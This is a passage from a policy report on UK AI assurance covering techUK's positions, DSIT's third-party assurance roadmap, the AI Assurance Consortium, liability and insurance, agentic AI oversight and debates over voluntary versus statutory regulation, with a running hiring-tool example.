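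Firms sometimes want more regulation. In one of the report's cases, Wayve, which develops self-driving cars, warned that the UK could lose the market unless the government legislated by 2025. It wanted a legal framework for safety and assurance because this would reassure the public and give companies the certainty to invest. Without one, Wayve could test its cars but not deploy them commercially.

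The report also cites a study in which 90% of large private organisations had adopted AI or planned to, against 48% of small and medium-sized ones. techUK repeated both figures in its account of a later workshop on AI at work. The figures predate most companies' experience of generative AI, so they are poor evidence of how far small firms lag behind large ones now.

### Buying AI

Most organisations buy their AI, and a buyer often cannot see how the supplier trained it. An employer using a CV-screening tool, for example, may not know whose applications the supplier used or how the supplier labelled good candidates. The employer has to rely on the supplier's documents and on promises in the contract.

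techUK brought suppliers, buyers, lawyers and risk managers together in March 2026 to discuss which questions a buyer should ask. In techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), the association reported that buyers rarely request model cards, largely because most procurement staff cannot interpret them. Suppliers' disclosures were mostly inadequate, and buyers lacked the bargaining power or technical knowledge to demand more. Suppliers also switch on AI features in products that customers already have, sometimes without telling them. An employer could find itself using a CV screener that it never chose.

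The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) put numbers on the problem in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), their survey of financial firms. Adoption had reached 86%, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, up from 75% in the Bank of England's 2024 survey. Wraight (2026) gave the figures on suppliers in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*:

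| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party share of all reported AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems (those that matter most) | 35% | 53% |
| Respondents with deep knowledge of their third-party systems | – | 24% |
| Respondents with deep knowledge of systems built in-house | – | 77% |
| Respondents relying on supplier assurance and contracts | – | 81% |

Financial firms are buying more of their most important AI systems, although they understand bought systems much less well. The ten firms with the most AI accounted for 43% of all systems, so the percentages of systems mainly describe large institutions. Firms also rated their own knowledge. Even so, techUK regards finance as comparatively advanced in assurance, and a school or small employer probably knows less about its suppliers' AI than a bank does.

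A buyer can learn something about an AI tool by testing it, even without seeing the training data. The employer could run the CV tool on past applications and calculate the selection rates itself. In a case from the 2023 adoption report, Nationwide Building Society used software from Hazy to create artificial records that kept the statistical patterns of real customer data. Nationwide could then try out suppliers without handing over customers' details, and it cut data preparation time from six months to three days. Such trials would reveal poor results but not always their cause, and artificial records may miss rare cases.

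Participants at the procurement workshop also favoured certifying individual products and setting a minimum set of checks that any organisation could make. Product certification would suit the employer better than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, if there were a standard for the product to meet.

Critics doubt that buyers can do this policing at all. The University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI* identifies both a lack of skills and a conflict of interest. A public body that wants to deploy a system must also use the contract to protect people from it, and better training would not remove that conflict. Global Government Forum's *Buying AI* describes local authorities that could not hold suppliers to account or obtain important information. A list of good questions won't help a council much if the supplier can refuse to answer and the council has no alternative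 supplier.

Employers need the same information to be open with their staff. At techUK's 3 March workshop with DSIT and the Department for Business and Trade, members advised plain language, support from senior managers and attention to what employees care about. They saw AI as an extension of earlier workplace technology, but with particular risks of discrimination. They thought the government's draft tools could start useful conversations and help a business show its efforts. The participants came from techUK's digital ethics and skills groups, and techUK's account mentions no trade unions. Workers might have asked for more, such as the right to object before a monitoring system goes live.

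### Liability and insurance

In 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted on 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. techUK supported most of the draft in its *Response to Consultation* but named three gaps: the role of insurance, liability when several companies supply parts of a system, and the risks of frontier AI (the most capable models).

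techUK argued that existing liability rules assume an identifiable person made a decision. A bank may use one company's application, which runs on a second company's cloud and relies on a third's model. The bank's compliance team may have approved the system without being able to audit it fully. Members' procurement teams told techUK that liability was "increasingly unplaceable".

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, is more confident. According to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), it concluded that contract, negligence and product liability law can already deal with harm from AI. The two positions are compatible because a court can settle a dispute with existing law, but a buyer wants to know beforehand who would pay. If the supplier of the CV tool had capped its liability at one year's fee, the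 employer might have to pay the rest of a large discrimination claim, even if the law was clear.

techUK asked the FSB to recognise the difficulty but did not propose who should pay. Its members include companies at every point in the chain, so any answer would move costs from some of them to others.

Insurance could give firms a financial reason to check their AI systems. An insurer might charge an employer less if an independent audit found no unfair selection, or refuse cover without an audit. Philip Dawson of Armilla AI, which has sold AI liability insurance since April 2025, made this case at a techUK panel in February 2026. His company assesses the AI system itself before offering cover and has turned some applicants away.

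According to Buckley's account of the panel, *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (2026), Lukasz Szpruch of the University of Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute said that cyber insurers found security hard to assess and fell back on superficial surveys. Customers often chose the insurer that asked the fewest questions. He expected AI assurance to develop the same way without rigorous auditing standards, with providers competing on price instead of quality.

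techUK nevertheless told the FSB a few months later that cyber insurers' demands had "driven measurable improvements" in security. It gave no measurement and did not mention Szpruch's objection. Another panellist, Matthew McDermott, had said that cyber insurance helped make security controls normal, so the claim may be partly true. But techUK gave the regulators only the encouraging half of its own panel's evidence.

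Insurers also risk receiving many claims at once because of a fault in a tool their customers share, and better audits of individual firms won't solve this. Suppose 100 employers each have a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If their risks are independent, the insurer can expect about one claim, and more than five would be very rare. If all 100 use the same CV tool and a hidden fault would affect them all, the average is still one claim a year, but there is a 1% chance of 100 claims at once. The insurer must hold enough money to pay them, and it may not know that its customers share a supplier.

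### Agentic AI

Agentic AI systems plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little human direction. An agentic version of the CV tool might search for candidates, contact some and book interviews. An audit of its selection rates would miss people it never contacted, because they would not appear among the applicants.

techUK ran a four-part workshop series on agentic AI in 2026 and published *Agents of Change* (2026), a report on finance, that June. It put the share of surveyed firms "using or assessing" agentic AI in 2025 at 42%, a figure that doesn't separate a bank running an agent from one reading brochures. techUK also announced that the deployments in the report were "not pilots". Yet its response to the FSB explains that the accompanying collection labels each case as live at scale, live at limited scale, a pilot or a technical test. The labels are a real improvement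 on *Ethics in Action*, whose readers could not always tell how far a project had got, and they are a better guide than the announcement.

The most useful advice is about design. DXC Technology separates payment agents that only advise from those that assist with an action and those that execute it, and it builds in divided duties and an audit trail. Gifftid, which works on lending to small businesses, chose an auditable scoring method over a slightly more accurate one that was hard to explain. Both companies made these choices before deployment, when changing the design is usually cheaper.

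Human supervision is harder to arrange. A reviewer who must check 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks. techUK proposed that the FSB count oversight as meaningful only if the reviewer has the skill, time and authority to challenge the system. This is a better test than a signed form, and a firm could apply it by recording how long reviews take and how often reviewers overturn a decision.

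techUK also wanted the FSB to distinguish a one-off test from continuous assurance. A model can pass its technical checks while its results slowly change, which techUK calls behavioural drift. It presented this as a separate problem from data drift, although its own definition attributes the change to real-world data moving away from the training data, which is what data drift usually means. The practical advice is sound under either name. The employer should recalculate the CV tool's selection ratio regularly, and especially after the supplier updates the model.

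One-off approval is even weaker for frontier models. The FSB had acknowledged that it did not develop its practices to address these models' risks. techUK replied that companies update the models within weeks, while governance frameworks take years. It asked the FSB to commit to a timetable for reviewing the practices but did not suggest how often the reviews should happen.

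## The third-party assurance roadmap and the AI Assurance Consortium, September 2025 to December 2026

DSIT published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* on 3 September 2025. The CDEI's 2021 roadmap had covered all kinds of AI assurance, while this one deals mainly with firms that check other organisations' AI. An employer with doubts about its CV tool could hire such a firm instead of taking the supplier's word. DSIT noted that the public cares as much about who does the checking as how it is done. It also acknowledged that these firms make up a relatively small part of the UK's assurance market.

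### Four obstacles for outside assessors

DSIT grouped the obstacles under quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

Buyers cannot easily tell a good assessor from a bad one. People can already earn certificates in AI assurance, but DSIT found that none came from an organisation accredited by the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS). Standards bodies were still working out what a sound check involves. A misleading check can leave a buyer worse off than no check, and DSIT cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm, though that figure is heavily hedged.

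AI assurance skills are scarce partly because nobody has settled which skills the job needs. Research by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute found that AI auditors must be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Those who audit a company's governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who test models need deeper technical knowledge. Assurance firms mostly train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use.

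How much information an assessor needs depends on the question. To calculate the CV tool's ratio of 0.70, the assessor needs the tool's decisions and a record of each applicant's group. Finding out why the ratio is 0.70 may require access to the training data and the model's inner workings, which DSIT calls white-box access. Documents may be enough to show whether anyone at the supplier monitors the tool. Suppliers worry about trade secrets, and some have never kept the necessary records. A nervous supplier can also hand over too much and expose private data.

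DSIT considered technical and procedural remedies. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests the most capable models, had piloted secure enclaves with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. These protected environments let an evaluator work on a system without its owner giving up control of it. DSIT decided to start by mapping what assessors need for each type of check, and to use the results to write guidelines for assessors' clients. It promised only to "explore levers" for putting the guidelines into practice, so suppliers can still refuse access.

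On innovation, DSIT was concerned that AI would change faster than the methods for checking it, and that investors had little reason to fund new methods. It responded with an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, aimed at the risks of highly capable systems. That is about twenty times what DSIT had spent on its earlier Fairness Innovation Challenge, in which four teams, including one working on recruitment, shared just over £500,000 to develop bias audits.

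### Why DSIT began with people

DSIT weighed three ways of raising the quality of assurance services.

| Model | What somebody would approve | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | An individual assessor's skills and conduct | Buyers can recognise qualified people, and newcomers get a route into the field | Needs good training and agreement on what the profession covers |
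| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Customers get more consistent checks | Slow and costly, while best practice is still changing |
| Accreditation | The assurance firm | Independent evidence that the firm is competent and impartial | Few standards exist to accredit firms against |

DSIT chose to pursue professionalisation first because it thought the market too young for method certification or accreditation. Assessors often combine several methods to suit one client, which makes it hard to certify any single method. A certificate could also imply that experts agree when they don't. DSIT also pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the expense put many firms off. UKAS had begun piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC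 42001, but the scope was small.

The choice is defensible, since a profession can begin with a code of conduct before anyone agrees on the best bias metric. But the lack of standards limits what professionals can offer. Two qualified auditors could still choose different measures for the CV tool and report 0.70 and 0.89 without either behaving unethically. A code helps more when a client asks for a check on bias between men and women and then wants to advertise the tool as fair to everyone. It could require the auditor to state the limits of the work or turn the job down.

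DSIT left the certification of AI products out of scope. Participants at techUK's procurement workshop asked for exactly that six months later.

DSIT thought it might be premature to set up a regulated profession at once, so it planned to convene a consortium that would first write a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and the map of information needs. Certification or registration would follow, probably starting with auditors. The model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a standard of competence for people in cyber security and defines the field's specialisms.

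### The Consortium and techUK's place in it

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. Its first term is one year, and Emma McGuigan of BCS chairs it. The other core members named in BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* are UKAS, BSI, NPL, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. The last two core members are independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall.

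techUK is not on that list. It leads a separate Industry Advisory Group, and calls itself a delivery partner for the roadmap. In techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the association explained that the group would connect companies that build assurance tools with buyers that deploy AI at scale, and that industry's experience should inform every workstream. Neither techUK nor BCS named the group's members in announcing it. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether it includes anyone like the employer with the CV tool, or mostly large suppliers and audit firms.

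The Consortium's remit has grown since DSIT first described it. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out five workstreams, three of which match DSIT's original tasks. Of the other two, one covers data standards and how British arrangements fit with those of the EU and the US, and the other covers how the profession might grow over five years.

DSIT had put registration after the first-year tasks, but BCS lists a registration process among the first-year outputs, alongside the code of ethics. BCS suggests that assessors would probably use a professional register to show that they follow the code.

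BCS has wanted AI practitioners to be professionally registered for years. In its policy recommendations, it asked the government to make registration a requirement, ideally with chartered status, which BCS itself awards. DSIT then cited this call as a sign of growing demand. When the roadmap appeared, BCS welcomed it as reflecting its members' "long-standing recommendations", and BCS now chairs the body that will design the registration process. In September 2026 its deputy president, Emma Logan, was still arguing publicly for a more professional AI industry, according to a report from a Scottish technology conference, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026). A professional body is a natural source of advice on professions, but it is also the kind of organisation that would collect the registration fees, so the Consortium ought to consider other hosts for the register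 before choosing one.

techUK declared at the launch that the UK was building the infrastructure of trust "and building it well", before the Consortium had produced anything. The programme for its anniversary event on 28 September, techUK's *One year on* (2026), described the code, the skills framework and the information map as still under way. The Consortium has until June 2027 to finish them.

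A new prime minister took office in July 2026, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over from DSIT. GOV.UK now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, but such labels are routine after a change of government and don't mean that ministers have abandoned a policy. Narayan kept the AI portfolio and gained a seat at the cabinet table. Work on the Consortium's tasks continued into the autumn, and in November *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) still treated the roadmap and its fund as current policy.

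### Measurement and the innovation fund

The fund has moved more slowly than DSIT intended. The first round was due to open in spring 2026, but techUK was still asking in its September programme what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

One part of it, NPL's new Centre for AI Measurement, already exists to apply the methods of metrology, the science of measurement, to AI testing. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, explained that this matters to buyers because a test shows how a system performed on particular data, and they also need to know the conditions, the uncertainty in the result and how far it applies elsewhere.

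For the CV tool, the 95% confidence interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.43 to 1.14 with 100 applicants in each group, and from about 0.60 to 0.82 with 1,000. The employer needs the auditor to report this interval as well as the 0.70. Even the narrower interval describes one set of applicants for one set of jobs, so an employer hiring nurses cannot assume that results from testing the tool on accountants would apply.

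NPL could help by getting assessors to report such figures in the same way, though not by setting an acceptable ratio. In September 2026 NPL opened a call for evidence, which closed on 9 October, to help decide which testing problems the centre should tackle first. The questions went to developers, assurance firms, buyers, researchers and regulators. Crick pointed out that the questionnaire's list of sectors had no category for the creative industries, media, sport or heritage, though people in those fields could choose "Other".

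### Two forecasts for one market

In November 2024 DSIT reported that the UK's AI assurance market could pass £6.53 billion by 2035. Ten months later the foreword to the roadmap gave £18.8 billion for the same year. Both figures are gross value added, roughly the value of what firms sell minus the cost of what they buy to produce it. The market would have to grow about 19% a year from £1 billion in 2024 to reach the lower forecast, and about 31% a year to reach the higher one.

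The most likely reason for the gap is that the forecasts assume different levels of AI use. DSIT made the higher figure conditional on the UK dealing with barriers to widespread AI adoption, and if many more organisations use AI, there are many more systems to check. This is an inference, because DSIT did not show its calculation in the roadmap or explain why it had nearly tripled the earlier figure.

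People have used the two forecasts interchangeably. In its announcement of the Consortium, BCS gave the £18.8 billion figure and then quoted techUK's Sue Daley as saying that the market could grow "six-fold over the next decade", which is close to the older forecast. techUK used "nearly £19 billion" in an article that same month. Cavanaugh and Camilleri moved the date for the larger sum up to 2030, which would require growth of about 63% a year.

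The market's initial size is also somewhat uncertain. The roadmap's foreword gives a figure of more than 524 companies in the market, while its introduction refers to an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms, and DSIT does not reconcile the two figures.

The higher forecast looks ambitious given the staff it would require. The sector employs about 12,500 people. At current output per worker, £6.53 billion would require around 80,000 people and £18.8 billion around 230,000. Automated testing could greatly reduce those numbers, but assurance firms already say they cannot find enough skilled staff, and the Consortium is only now defining the skills needed.

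Neither forecast is much help in estimating how many AI systems will be independently checked. Third-party assessors have only a small share of the current market, which could grow to £18.8 billion mostly through other kinds of assurance work.

### Objections to a voluntary market

A supplier that suspects its CV tool is unfair has a reason not to order an audit. A better code of ethics for auditors won't change that, because auditors only audit the suppliers that hire them. techUK replies that suppliers face other pressure, because investors ask for evidence of assurance before investing, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and procurement teams write it into contracts. Some of this is clearly happening, but techUK gives no figures for how common it is. Its own procurement workshop had heard in March 2026 that buyers rarely ask for model cards.

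In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI Bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses of AI and strong sanctions. It found the law on AI patchy and confused, with many regulators and no one coordinating them. It heard about AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and AI that profiled prisoners in ways that most affected Black and minority ethnic people.

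The committee also objected that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. The employer with the CV tool could be held responsible for a design it never saw. The employer might learn of the risk from a voluntary audit, but the audit would not move responsibility back to the supplier. The committee wanted the law to place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

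techUK's answer to calls for regulation is that assurance is the "how" and regulation the "what". A law sets the requirement, and assurance shows whether a firm has met it. On this view an AI Bill would give assessors more to do, and the two sides have less to argue about than they seem to. This is right as far as it goes, and the assessors whom the Consortium wants to train would be useful under almost any law. But it doesn't meet the committee's complaint, which is mainly about the "what". For the CV tool, there is still no required audit and no agreed figure for an auditor to test against.

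Voluntary arrangements can be fragile, as AISI's access to the most capable models recently showed. AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models before release. In September 2026, according to reporting cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI got its access back after 17 days. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the UK's safety framework. It warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor disclosure of incidents, but it also said the UK could become a leading exporter of AI assurance.

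Ministers have left open the option of legislation. In a letter to that committee's chair on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Neither statement commits the government to an AI Bill or to compulsory audits.

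Government contracts could create demand for assurance without a general law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set assurance requirements for these contracts, especially in critical infrastructure, and that UKAS then approve firms able to meet them. AISI would need a wider mandate, which they admit is a political decision. The idea resembles the procurement condition that DSIT considered for its AI Management Essentials tool, except that outsiders would do the checking instead of the suppliers. It wouldn't cover companies that don't sell to the government.

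Making audits compulsory would not settle who pays for them. A supplier that hires its own auditor can switch to a more lenient one the next year, and the CDEI had already pointed to the failure of credit rating agencies before 2008. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

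The roadmap addresses this through professional ethics. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* reports that the accountants' institute welcomed DSIT's attention to assessors' independence, competence and ethics, which match principles in its own code. Accountants have long experience of being paid by the companies they examine. But a code needs a penalty for breaking it. If the Consortium creates a register, it could remove a dishonest auditor, but removal would hurt the auditor only if clients insisted on registered auditors. If the register were voluntary, a supplier looking for a lenient audit could hire an unregistered auditor.

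Critics can also object to techUK's role, since it represents many of the companies whose systems assessors would check. Daley defends this role by saying that the Consortium's work should be "grounded in how industry operates today". Companies do know which records exist and what a test would cost, and a framework written without them might be unusable. But industry today also operates with the secrecy that DSIT identified as an obstacle. Members' interests conflict most over the information map, because techUK's developer members may want to disclose as little as possible, while its audit firms need more. techUK could make its role much easier to judge by publishing the advisory group's membership and advice, including where members disagreed.

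The core group provides some balance. Lara Groves of the Ada Lovelace Institute said at the launch that the institute's research supported professionalisation, which would help companies that want to demonstrate trustworthiness and serve the public interest. techUK put the institute's study on professionalisation, *Going Pro?*, on the reading list for its September event. The institute's support matters because it does not sell audits or certificates. But the core group includes no trade union or consumer organisation, and nobody who speaks specifically for people like the applicants whom the CV tool rejects. The public cares who does the checking, so it may also care who set the rules they follow.

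techUK planned the September event around the roadmap's four actions. One session was to test the draft skills framework against practitioners' experience, and another was to look at where information sharing between developers and assessors gets stuck. The programme for the Digital Ethics Summit on 2 December was broader and less confident. techUK counted the Consortium, AISI and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the institutions it had called for over the years, but added that other bodies had closed and might have left gaps. It asked the opening panel, which included Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute and the lawyer Jonathan Kewley, what the digital ethics community had missed in ten years. For a later panel on British leadership in trustworthy AI, techUK observed that people often invoke "trust" more than they define it.
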